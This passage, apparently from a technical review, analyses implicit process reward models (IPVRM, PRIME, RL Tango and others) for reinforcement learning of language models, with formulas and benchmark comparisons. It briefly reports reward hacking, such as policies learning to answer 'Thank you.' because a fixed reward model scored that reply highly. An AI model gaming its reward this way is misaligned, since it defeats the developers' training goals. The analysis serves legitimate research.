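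Log-ratio models are sometimes more accurate than ordinary ones. When Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on general chat and tested them on maths and code, the log-ratio models were right 72.0 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 62.1 per cent. But their sensitivity to wording is a particular concern in reinforcement learning, because the policy's wording changes as it trains.

### Training on every prefix

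Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, blame the poor prefix scores on a mismatch between training and use. The loss depends only on the total for a finished response, but in use the model has to score parts of it. Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but applies the loss at every token. It first divides the prefix score by the number of tokens so far, because the sum tends to grow with length:

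$$\bar v_t = \frac{q_t}{t}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,l \log \sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big]$$

T is the length of the response, and l is again the label for its final answer. The margin m pushes the scores of correct responses above m and those of incorrect responses below −m.

Each response is one sampled continuation of each of its own prefixes, so developers can give every prefix the response's final label, even though a wrong solution often starts well. If four responses to the ticket problem share a first line and two of them are right, that line gets the labels 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average to a success rate of 0.5. This average is a soft Monte Carlo label made from responses the developers already had. A prefix that occurs in only one response gets a single label, so the model has to generalise from similar prefixes.

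The score is not a true probability, because Gao, Chen and colleagues kept one right and one wrong response per problem and used a margin of 5, and both choices distort the success rate. They describe the score as a way to separate good prefixes from bad ones.

The table compares IPVRM with an ordinary implicit PRM on four small models. It gives F1 on the error-finding test ProcessBench and average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

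| | ProcessBench, implicit PRM | ProcessBench, IPVRM | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Training on prefixes made every model better at finding errors but had little effect on choosing among finished answers, except with the smallest Qwen model. This would be expected if the old loss had constrained totals well but their parts poorly. The gain in error finding was smallest on Qwen3-8B, the largest model, so the problem may matter less at larger sizes. Part of the gain may also come from better handling of unfamiliar formats, since the training solutions marked their steps with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, which the ProcessBench solutions lack.

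*The Weakest Link Tells It All* and ProcessBench both treat a prefix as correct if it contains no error so far. IPVRM instead estimates whether the response will succeed, so an error that the policy later corrects gets a positive label. When Gao, Chen and colleagues gave early prefixes more weight in the loss, error detection improved and best-of-N selection got worse. Giving late prefixes more weight had the opposite effect.

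A reward model can learn step scores from final answers without a log-ratio. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave every step the same label as the final answer and trained an ordinary step classifier on those labels. Because the labels can be wrong, the classifier can also assign some probability to a third, undecided category. It reached an average F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a similar model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels and 56.5 for one trained on human labels.

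In a test on a fifth of the data, the method had an F1 of 28.5 without two of its refinements. The first refinement randomly leaves the undecided category out of the loss, so that the classifier can't predict it every time. This raised F1 to 34.3. The second gives the last step three times the weight, and raised F1 to 49.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from emphasizing the step where the final label is most reliable. The method was also erratic, since doubling the data from 20 to 40 per cent of the full set lowered F1 from 49.1 to 41.7.

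Unlike a step classifier, the log-ratio scores every possible next token in a single pass, and Gao, Chen and colleagues use these scores in their reinforcement learning. But this brings back part of the mismatch they set out to remove, because IPVRM learns the average log-ratio per token, while the reward for a new token is the change in the total. For example, if ten tokens have a total of 5, their average is 0.5. An eleventh token that adds 0.3 earns a positive reward, even though it lowers the average to about 0.48.

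Gao, Chen and colleagues tested how well these token rewards predict success. They took 2,500 possible next tokens in partly written solutions and had the policy finish each solution once. The correlation between a token's reward and a correct final answer was 0.02. A low correlation is unsurprising because one token rarely decides a long solution, but it means the rewards are at best a weak local hint. The researchers describe them that way and keep the verifiable reward in training.

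The chance of success from a prefix also depends on which model writes the rest. A policy that has learned to check its arithmetic will recover from mistakes that used to lead to wrong final answers, so scores learned from its older responses will be too low for steps with those mistakes. Developers can retrain this kind of reward model while the policy trains, because new responses need only final-answer labels.

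## How is the reward model updated alongside the policy, and what does updating prevent?

Developers can keep a reward model current by training it on the policy's newest responses while the policy trains. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called PRIME, which does this with an implicit process reward model. In the paper's experiments, a fixed reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, while updated ones became more accurate. But the updates depend only on whether each final answer is correct, so they can't correct a reward for bad reasoning that still reaches the right answer.

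### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

A reward model usually learns from responses written before reinforcement learning begins. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score text unlike the text it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a model fitted to the starting policy's responses gives inconsistent estimates for a later policy, so more of the same data would not fix them. Its method retrains the reward model after every few policy updates, giving more weight to old responses that the current policy would be likely to write. Retraining clearly improved results on summarisation and chat, where the labels were human preferences between whole responses.

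Renewing step labels takes much more computation. In each round of PRIME, the policy writes 1,024 responses. If each had ten steps, labelling them all by the Math-Shepherd method would take another 81,920 continuations. Cui and colleagues reran VinePPO, a similar method that samples continuations throughout training to estimate the chance of success from each step. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 96 training steps took VinePPO 13.94 hours and PRIME 1.22 hours, and the two reached similar accuracy.

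An implicit PRM avoids this cost because it learns from final-answer labels, which outcome-only training already needs.

### One round of PRIME

Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked solutions, most of them in maths and coding. They made three copies of the resulting checkpoint: the policy, the reward model and the reference model. Each round then has seven stages:

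1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. A rule checks the responses. A maths response earns 1 or 0, and a program earns the fraction of tests it passes.
3. PRIME drops prompts with an average score below 0.2 or above 0.8. With four responses to a maths problem, this keeps only problems with at least one right and one wrong answer.
4. The reward model and the reference model score every token. The token's reward is β times the log-ratio of their probabilities, with β at 0.05.
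5. The reward model trains on the same responses with the cross-entropy loss for implicit PRMs.
6. PRIME combines the token rewards and the verifiable reward into an advantage for each token.
7. The policy trains on these advantages with PPO's clipped loss, which discourages large changes in a token's probability.

In the first round, the reward model and the reference model are identical, so every token's process reward is zero and the policy learns only from the verifiable reward. The process rewards become nonzero as the reward model learns from the labels.

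The token rewards in stage 4 come from the reward model before its current update. Cui and colleagues also tried updating the reward model first and then rescoring the responses. This made it more accurate on those responses, as expected after training on their labels, but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

Updating the reward model takes about 150 seconds per round. A round takes 680 seconds in total, 28 per cent more than the 531 seconds for outcome-only training.

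### What the formula credits

For token t of response i, in a group of K responses, PRIME's advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\gamma^{\,s-t}\big(r_\phi(y_s^i) - b_i\big) + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_o(y^j)$$

$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{r_\phi(y^j)}{T_j}$$

Here r_φ is the process reward, r_o is the verifiable reward and T_i is the response's length in tokens. The last two terms are ordinary RLOO. The baseline b_i is the average process reward per token in the other responses. The paper's formula omits the division by length, but its text describes averaged rewards and its GRPO version divides by length.

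Without discounting, the sum becomes much simpler. Let q_t be the score of the response up to token t. Each token's reward is the change in this score, so the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_s) = \sum_{s=t}^{T}(q_s - q_{s-1}) = q_T - q_{t-1}$$

The advantage is therefore

$$A_t = \big(\text{RLOO on } r_o\big) + q_T - q_{t-1} - (T - t + 1)\,b$$

A token's process return is the score of the full response minus the score of the text before that token. Take the two-continuation version of the ticket problem, in which the shared opening scored 0.18, the right response 0.77 and the wrong response −1.43. Leaving out the baseline, the process returns are:

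| Process return | First token of the opening | First token of the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Right response | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Wrong response | −1.43 | −1.61 |

The opening is correct and has a positive score, but under sum-form credit its first token still gets −1.43 in the wrong response. The policy therefore still has to compare responses to learn that the opening did not cause the error.

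### Reward or baseline?

Cui and colleagues also tested the implicit PRM as a value model, which supplies a baseline instead of a reward. They used REINFORCE for this comparison, so the formulas contain no leave-one-out terms:

$$A_t^{\text{reward}} = r_o + q_T - q_{t-1} \qquad\qquad A_t^{\text{baseline}} = r_o - q_{t-1}$$

The only difference is q_T, the reward model's score for the whole response, which is the same for every token. Both versions therefore distinguish between the tokens of a response in the same way.

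The prefix score q_{t−1} depends only on text before token t, so subtracting it affects the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. The reward version adds q_T, which changes the expected gradient. On average, PRIME therefore trains the policy to maximise the verifiable reward plus a learned score for the whole response, which is the kind of score an ORM provides. This description leaves out the length term, and it is only approximate because PPO clips its updates and makes several per batch.

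Cui and colleagues found that the reward version "greatly outperforms" the alternatives on training rewards, but the gaps on the test benchmarks are smaller. The table gives accuracy after 240 steps, with and without AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

| Use of the implicit PRM | Advantage | Average of seven benchmarks, per cent | Average without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r_o | 36.0 | 40.8 |
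| None, but with an ordinary value network | r_o − V | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| As a baseline | r_o − q_{t−1} | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| As a reward | r_o + q_T − q_{t−1} | 37.8 | 42.9 |

The reward version leads the baseline version by 1.2 points, or by 2.9 without AIME. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. But both versions have the same token-level terms, so the lead must come from q_T, not from finer credit within a response.

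q_T could help in at least two ways. It can separate wrong responses that receive the same verifiable reward. It may also simply strengthen the outcome signal. According to Cui and colleagues, the best possible reward model would satisfy q_T = r_o + c, where c is the same for all responses to a prompt. Adding q_T would then double the weight of the verifiable reward. A run that gave every token the same bonus q_T, with no token-level rewards, would show how much the token-level detail contributes.

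The baseline version may also have performed poorly because q is on a different scale from the expected reward. A good baseline estimates the expected reward, which lies between 0 and 1 here, while q is a scaled log-ratio and can take any value.

### Does the shaping guarantee apply?

Cui and colleagues also justify PRIME by treating the prefix score as a potential, which makes the token rewards a case of potential-based shaping. This kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and can speed up learning, which they say matches their results. The token reward q_t − q_{t−1} has the right form, but the guarantee that the best policy stays the same has other conditions.

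The most serious problem is the final potential. Grześ showed that it must be zero, or at least the same for every ending. In PRIME it is q_T, which the cross-entropy loss is designed to push in opposite directions for right and wrong responses. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't end at zero unless the developer explicitly forces it to.

If PRIME did impose it, the process return from token t would be 0 − q_{t−1} and the advantage would be r_o − q_{t−1}, which is exactly the baseline version. So the guarantee covers only the version that Cui and colleagues found weaker, not the one they recommend.

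Giving up the guarantee can be a reasonable choice. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potential non-zero because otherwise every episode that misses the goal has the same return. This may change the best policy, but it is accepted in exchange for faster learning. PRIME makes the same trade, with the risk that errors in q_T can outweigh the verifiable reward. If the reward model gives each token of a wrong 500-token response about 4 per cent more probability than the reference model does, the response earns a process reward of about 1, as much as a right answer earns from the verifiable reward.

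The baseline causes a second problem. PRIME subtracts b once for every remaining token, so the total effect depends on the response's length. For responses sampled from the reference model, the expected log-ratio at each token can't be positive, so b will often be negative, at least early in training. Subtracting a negative b adds a small bonus for each token.

Suppose b is −0.001 and two responses, one of 500 tokens and one of 1,000, both have a total process reward of −0.5. The 500-token response ends up with 0 and the 1,000-token response with +0.5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. PURE's abandoned step-level baseline had the opposite bias, favouring answers with a single step.

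With a per-token average, the constant c in the reward model's scores cancels fully only if the responses PRIME compares are equally long. This weakens another of Cui and colleagues' arguments, that c cancels in these comparisons.

The third problem, which matters less, is that the potential changes whenever the reward model updates. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee can still hold when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), however, notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential and the policy change together, and recommends a fixed potential. In PRIME, a single version of the reward model scores all the tokens in a response, so the intermediate scores still cancel, leaving q_T. The policy is therefore trained toward a target that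 changes with every reward model update.

### What updating changed

To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues trained another reward model, EurusPRM. They started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained it on 500,000 extra responses written by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They then compared three runs:

- **EurusPRM, fixed.** Its accuracy started high and gradually fell as the policy trained.
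- **EurusPRM, updated.** Its accuracy rose during training, and the policy did better than with the fixed version.
- **The policy's own starting checkpoint, updated.** This reward model had no training beforehand, but it produced the best policy of the three.

The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores a right response above a wrong one. Updating kept the scores for whole responses accurate, but this accuracy doesn't measure whether the scores for individual steps improved. For PRIME, whole-response accuracy may matter more, since only q_T changes the expected gradient.

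Without updates, the third reward model would stay identical to the reference model and give every token zero reward, so training with it would be the same as outcome-only training. Cui and colleagues therefore count PRIME's lead over outcome-only training as further evidence for updating. But that comparison also tests whether a learned reward helps at all, so only the two EurusPRM runs isolate the effect of updating.

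The reason the extra training did harm is less clear. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint reduces the mismatch between them, but EurusPRM also came from that checkpoint. A separate experiment suggests that sharing a starting model matters little. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave average accuracies of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 per cent, so the only one that matched the policy's size led by just 0.6 percentage points.

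A more likely explanation is that EurusPRM learned features of Llama and Qwen text that worked poorly for judging the policy's own responses. This would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that log-ratio models depend heavily on wording.

Updating the reward model can undo some kinds of reward hacking. PURE's policies learned to answer "Thank you." because a fixed PRM kept giving that reply a high score. In PRIME, the rule that checks answers would mark the reply wrong, and the next update would lower its score. But the repetitive responses that ruined another PURE run reached the right answer, so an update would raise their scores. PRIME also needs a known answer for every prompt, but PURE's process-only training did not.

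An updated reward model may not work for training a new policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier evidence that reward functions learned during training can fail when a new policy trains on them from scratch. In its own tests on control tasks, new policies did well with the finished reward functions, but on glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the original had. Updating keeps a reward model accurate for the responses the policy currently writes, but not necessarily for other responses.

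### Which reference model to use

The reference model can stay fixed at the starting checkpoint, or it can be the version of the policy that generated the current responses. The second option saves computation because PPO already needs that policy's probabilities for those responses. Keeping the starting checkpoint lets developers measure and penalise how far the policy has drifted from it. Cui and colleagues found that both options gave similar training rewards.

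Gao, Chen and colleagues found that a moving reference worked better than a fixed one in their method, IPVRM, raising average accuracy from 15.2 to 16.7 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B. A prefix score averages over possible continuations. If the policy has drifted far from a fixed reference, its responses are a poor sample of those continuations, and correcting for the difference makes the estimate very noisy. IPVRM also scores likely tokens that the policy did not choose, so the reference may matter more there than in PRIME. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also uses the old policy as the reference in its method for agents.

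Moving the reference with the policy makes the process reward pull the policy towards the reward model, because the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is then at most zero and reaches zero only when the two models agree. The reward model isn't necessarily better at solving problems, since Yuan and colleagues found that cross-entropy training made theirs worse at it. The verifiable reward is therefore still needed to steer the policy towards correct answers.

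The choice of loss seems to matter less. After 96 steps, PRIME reached 32.3 per cent with cross-entropy and 32.4 per cent with the DPO loss. Cui and colleagues kept cross-entropy because it uses less memory.

### When updating makes the reward model worse

Training on the newest responses can also damage a reward model. Gao, Chen and colleagues updated IPVRM during training on Llama-3.2-1B without special precautions. The reward model's accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a fixed reward model.

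They attribute the failure to unbalanced labels. An easy prompt yields almost only right answers and a hard one almost only wrong answers, so a reward model can reduce its loss by judging the prompt and ignoring the reasoning. They made two corrections:

- **Reweighting the responses.** If 90 per cent of the responses to a prompt are right, each right one gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9. Both groups then have the same total weight.
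- **Shifting the score by the prompt's difficulty.** The loss adds the log-odds of the policy's success rate to the score, so the reward model has to learn only what the success rate doesn't already predict.

Either correction kept the updates stable, and using both worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two together raised the policy's average accuracy from 15.4 to 16.7 per cent.

PRIME's filter gives similar protection by removing prompts with one-sided results. Cui and colleagues introduced it partly for this reason, and it also made outcome-only training less noisy. *RLAnything* (2026), which trains a policy and a reward model together, supports this with a theorem showing that the reward model's training objective becomes badly unbalanced when nearly all attempts at a task succeed or nearly all fail. The method therefore moderates task difficulty, using thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8.

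### A verifier that writes its judgements

*RL Tango* (2025), from researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, trains a different kind of reward model alongside the policy. Its verifier is a language model that reads the problem and the whole solution, writes a short analysis of each step, and marks the step correct or incorrect. It then judges the solution as a whole. A solution with K steps receives a reward of 1/K for each step marked correct and −1/K for each marked incorrect.

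Tango trains the verifier with reinforcement learning too. The verifier gets a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the checked answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. No one labels the steps, so the hope is that the verifier will learn to judge them well because doing so helps it reach the right verdict.

Tango first trains the verifier alone for 40 steps, then updates it once for every three policy updates. Early on, most of the policy's solutions are wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. Tango prevents this by giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever are rarer, much as Gao, Chen and colleagues did.

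The policy's advantage is a weighted mix of an outcome part and a step part:

$$A_t = (1-\alpha)\,A_t^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,A_t^{\text{step}}$$

With GRPO, the step-reward weight α starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001, so the step rewards mainly influence early training. *RL Tango* cites the risk of reward hacking later in training as one reason for the decay. This schedule is in tension with the paper's claim that written, randomly sampled judgements resist hacking, because it removes most of the opportunity for hacking.

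Dividing by K is meant to stop the policy from gaining by changing its number of steps, but normalisation undoes this. Tango subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward, divides by the standard deviation and sums the results from each step onward. Suppose a group has a four-step solution and a ten-step solution, and the verifier marks every step correct. Both earn a total of 1 before normalisation, but afterwards the first step has a step advantage of +6.3 in the short solution and −6.3 in the long one. With α at 0.1, these become about ±0.63, which is large enough to matter beside outcome advantages of around ±1.

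After 200 policy updates, Tango with GRPO averaged 46.1 per cent on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for GRPO with the outcome reward alone. Part of the gain comes from small benchmarks, but accuracy also rose by 6.8 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on OlympiadBench. Tango reached GRPO's final MATH-500 accuracy in 60 policy updates instead of 200. That comparison excludes the computation for training the verifier and writing an analysis of every solution.

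*RL Tango* also reports that, with the same training data and base model, Tango averaged 49.5 per cent in its final comparison and PRIME averaged 44.8. About 4 points of the 4.7-point lead come from two small benchmarks. Tango solved three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 and four more of the 40 on AMC 2023. It led by 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.6 on OlympiadBench.

One experiment measured step accuracy directly, using a simple task with known step labels. The policy had to join the last letters of the words in a list. When the verifier trained alongside the policy, it became better at judging both steps and final answers. When the verifier stayed fixed, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below outcome-only training. But the fixed verifier was inaccurate from the start, so this result is stronger evidence that an inaccurate verifier hurts training than that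 a stale one does. The task also makes step errors easy to infer, because a wrong letter normally makes the final answer wrong.

Mathematics is harder, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. The problem asks how many integers n make a certain expression in log n a real number. One step correctly lists ranges of log n to check, but the verifier mistakes them for ranges of n and marks the step incorrect. The solution's final answer is 1,000 instead of 901, so the verifier is right to judge the solution incorrect overall, and it earns the full reward for correctness with no training penalty for mislabelling the step.

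*RL Tango*'s trained verifier had an average F1 score of 43.9 on ProcessBench. The paper calls this the best result among models of its size, but PURE's PRM, which learned from human step labels, had already scored 57.5. FreePRM, which learned only from final answers, scored 53.0.

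## How large is the gain over outcome-only training when the reward model is updated online?

In its developers' experiments, PRIME scored about 2 to 4 points higher than outcome-only training after the same number of steps. When another group reran both methods, the gain was 1.1 points. Neither group reports how much scores varied across repeated runs. Each PRIME step also takes longer, so the gain for the same training time may be smaller.

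### PRIME against outcome-only RLOO

For their main comparison, Cui and colleagues trained two models from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one with PRIME and one with RLOO on the verifiable reward alone. The table gives the scores after 240 steps on five maths benchmarks and two programming benchmarks (LeetCode and LiveCodeBench).

| Accuracy, per cent | Starting checkpoint | Outcome-only RLOO | PRIME | PRIME's lead |
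|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 3.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 5.0 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 2.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 4.9 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 2.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Average, as published | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 4.1 |
| Average, recalculated | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 2.9 |

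The outcome-only run's seven scores average 38.1, which doesn't match its published average. PRIME's lead is therefore 2.9 points, not the 4.1 implied by the published average, unless the misprint is in one of the scores.

Two larger figures from the same paper measure different things. The 15.1-point improvement in the abstract is the PRIME model's gain after 592 steps over the checkpoint it started from. Outcome-only training also produces much of that kind of gain, since by step 240 it had added 9.3 points and PRIME 12.2. The often-quoted 6.9 per cent is PRIME's lead in training reward, the score the policy earned from the answer checker on its training problems. The paper's introduction describes it as an improvement on challenging maths problems, so it is easy to mistake for a benchmark result.

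On AIME 2024, each model solved six of the 30 problems. To reduce noise, Cui and colleagues had the models attempt every AIME and AMC problem 16 times. PRIME averaged 17.3 per cent on AIME, against 15.4 for outcome-only training, and 49.2 per cent on AMC, against 43.8. The 5.4-point lead on AMC is larger than in the single-attempt result. Repeated attempts reduce the noise from sampling answers but not the random variation between training runs.

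Chance variation in training could strongly affect the measured gain. PRIME's seven-benchmark average was 36.8 at step 80, 36.5 at step 160 and 41.0 at step 240. The 4.5-point rise between the last two checkpoints is larger than PRIME's lead over the outcome-only run. Cui and colleagues say that PRIME was consistently ahead on the benchmarks, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the checkpoint chosen.

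They also added PRIME to three other algorithms, and these runs are better evidence that the gain is real.

| Average of seven benchmarks after 240 steps, per cent | Outcome only | With PRIME | Gain | Gain without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (recalculated) | 38.1 | 41.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

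Across the four algorithms and seven benchmarks, PRIME scored higher in 24 of 28 comparisons, lower in two and the same in two. It scored higher on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench with all four algorithms. Chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, although all eight runs started from one checkpoint and used the same training data. The gain with GRPO is the least certain, because more than half of it comes from solving two more AIME problems.

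### Longer runs and other starting points

To test whether PRIME's reward does more than speed up early learning, Cui and colleagues ran both methods for 800 steps, and PRIME was still 3.7 points ahead. When they raised the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 16 in another test, the lead was about 4.4 points. They report these results in charts, without a table of scores. Accuracy in the charts stays around 40 per cent or lower, while the main PRIME run reached 43.9 per cent at step 592, so the longer runs apparently used a different starting model or set of benchmarks. They are evidence, separate from the main experiment, that the lead can last.

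PRIME levelled off much sooner when training skipped the fine-tuning stage. The model trained directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B overtook Alibaba's instruction-tuned version within 32 steps but stopped improving after about 50. Cui and colleagues suspect that the policy's responses had become too similar. When responses to a prompt are nearly the same, the answer checker and reward model have little to compare. A 32-billion-parameter model overtook its instruction-tuned version within 16 steps. These experiments had no outcome-only run from the same base models, so they don't show how much of the rapid gain came from process rewards.

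Cui and colleagues also tried PRIME on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They copied the settings of DeepScaleR, an open project that had trained the same model on outcome rewards. PRIME took 330 steps and about 447 GPU hours to match the training reward that DeepScaleR had reached after 1,040 steps and roughly 600 GPU hours of its first stage. But on AIME 2024, the PRIME model scored 32.1 per cent and DeepScaleR's first-stage model scored 33.9. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different GPUs and Cui and colleagues had to read DeepScaleR's training curve off a chart.

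### What the extra time buys

Cui and colleagues report that a PRIME step takes 24 per cent longer than an outcome-only step, but the difference calculated from their timings is 28 per cent. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the overhead was lower, at about 18 per cent, because generating long responses takes up more of each step.

PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40 per cent as many steps. Its steps are slower, but this still took about half the time, so the claim that PRIME is twice as efficient holds for training reward. The benchmark scores at the reported checkpoints don't show which method was ahead after equal training time. PRIME completes about 187 steps in the time outcome-only training takes for 240, and it averaged 36.5 per cent at step 160 and 41.0 per cent at step 240. The outcome-only score of 38.1 per cent lies between the two.

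A small gain from a process reward can become a loss when methods are compared after equal training time instead of equal numbers of updates. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from a study of 1,668 training runs on six small models. One of the process rewards estimated the chance of success at several points in a response by sampling continuations. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this reward led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates but trailed it by 7.8 points after equal training time, because generating the continuations took up most of the run.

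PRIME generates no continuations, so it is closer to another method in the study, a learned critic. The critic is a small regression model that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal state, and the researchers refitted it throughout training. They used it in two ways over 24 random seeds:

- **As a step reward**, which credits each segment with the change in predicted success. With the same number of generated tokens, this ended 0.4 points behind outcome-only GRPO, a difference within the noise.
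- **As a baseline**, which subtracts the predicted success from the final reward. This ended 0.7 points ahead.

Fitting the critic added 23 to 24 per cent to training time, slightly less than PRIME's overhead. With equal training time, the two versions trailed by 1.2 and 0.7 points. PRIME's reported gains are larger and might remain when training time is equal, but the study did not train a policy with PRIME.

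### How strong was the baseline?

The gain over outcome-only training also depends on how well the outcome-only run was set up. *Stop Summation*, the PURE paper, lists the released PRIME model beside two outcome-only models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One is the paper's own run with only verifiable rewards, and the other is SimpleRL-Zoo, another group's reproduction of DeepSeek's training recipe.

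| Accuracy, per cent | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 79.2 | 38.6 | 42.1 | 26.7 | 57.8 | 48.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, outcome-only | 80.2 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| PURE's outcome-only run | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 |

PRIME's lead over SimpleRL-Zoo and PURE's run is less than one point, and most of it comes from solving one more AIME problem than either. On the three larger benchmarks, PRIME averages 53.3 per cent, SimpleRL-Zoo 53.9 and PURE's run 52.7. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the outcome-only run averaged 42.4 per cent on the five maths benchmarks after 240 steps. Other groups got much better results from outcome-only training on the same base model, so PRIME's lead in that experiment might shrink against a stronger baseline.

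The table can't settle that, because the three models differ in too many other ways:

- **Starting point.** PRIME began from a fine-tuned checkpoint, while PURE's run began from the base model. The fine-tuning may have been a handicap. According to the model card for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored 65.1 per cent on MATH-500, while *Stop Summation* gives 71.8 for the base model.
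- **Training data.** PRIME trained on 150,000 maths and programming prompts. PURE's run used about 8,000 maths problems, which its developers borrowed from the SimpleRL project.
- **Choice of checkpoint.** PURE's developers reported the best saved checkpoint of their own run.
- **Test problems.** PURE's AMC test has 40 problems, and a score of 57.8 per cent is impossible with 40. It does match 48 right answers out of 83. All five PRIME scores are identical to those on the model card, so PURE's developers probably copied them without testing the model again.

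The comparison therefore shows that outcome-only training can reach PRIME's level with far fewer training problems. It doesn't show how much PRIME's reward contributed, because an outcome-only run with PRIME's checkpoint and data might have scored lower than PRIME.

The learning rate alone can account for a gap of this size. When Singh and colleagues doubled it for outcome-only GRPO, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B but fell by about three points on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Cui and colleagues used a default rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy, half the rate PURE's developers used for outcome-only training. A rate that suits PRIME may be too low or too high for the outcome-only run, and finding out requires tuning each method separately.

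*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an outside replication. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO and with PRIME, for 432 steps each and on the same data. On the seven benchmarks that Cui and colleagues used, GRPO averaged 32.3 per cent and PRIME 33.4. PRIME was 5.8 points better on MATH-500 and 3.6 better on AMC, but slightly worse on OlympiadBench and both programming benchmarks. Wu and colleagues were introducing a rival method, SPRO, so they had less reason to tune PRIME carefully. PRIME's 1.1-point lead is still not far below the 1.7 points that Cui and colleagues found when they added PRIME to GRPO.

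Wu and colleagues also observed that PRIME's policy lost entropy, meaning its word choices became less varied. This fits the early plateau that Cui and colleagues saw when they trained from a base model.

SPRO averaged 36.6 per cent, and almost half of its lead over PRIME came from OlympiadBench. It has no separate reward model. It keeps a running total of how much more likely the current policy makes each token than the starting model did, and compares this total with the average at the same position in the other responses. The step signal therefore comes from what the policy has already learned from final answers, and it favours text that training has made more likely.

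There is some reason to doubt that such a signal identifies good steps. Singh and colleagues tested a similar log-ratio of policy and reference model as a control. They measured the cosine between the part of the training update that distinguishes tokens within a response and the direction that increases accuracy. It averaged −0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. PRIME's reward comes from a separate model trained on outcome labels, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

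### The step rewards inside outcome-only training

Outcome-only training may also be a stronger baseline than its equal credit for every token suggests. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that ordinary GRPO is equivalent to training with a certain kind of step reward. The paper appeared in September 2025 and was accepted at ICML 2026.

The argument starts from responses that begin with the same tokens. Credit and blame for this shared opening can cancel out, leaving a remainder that depends on the average outcome of those responses. That average therefore acts as a score for the opening.

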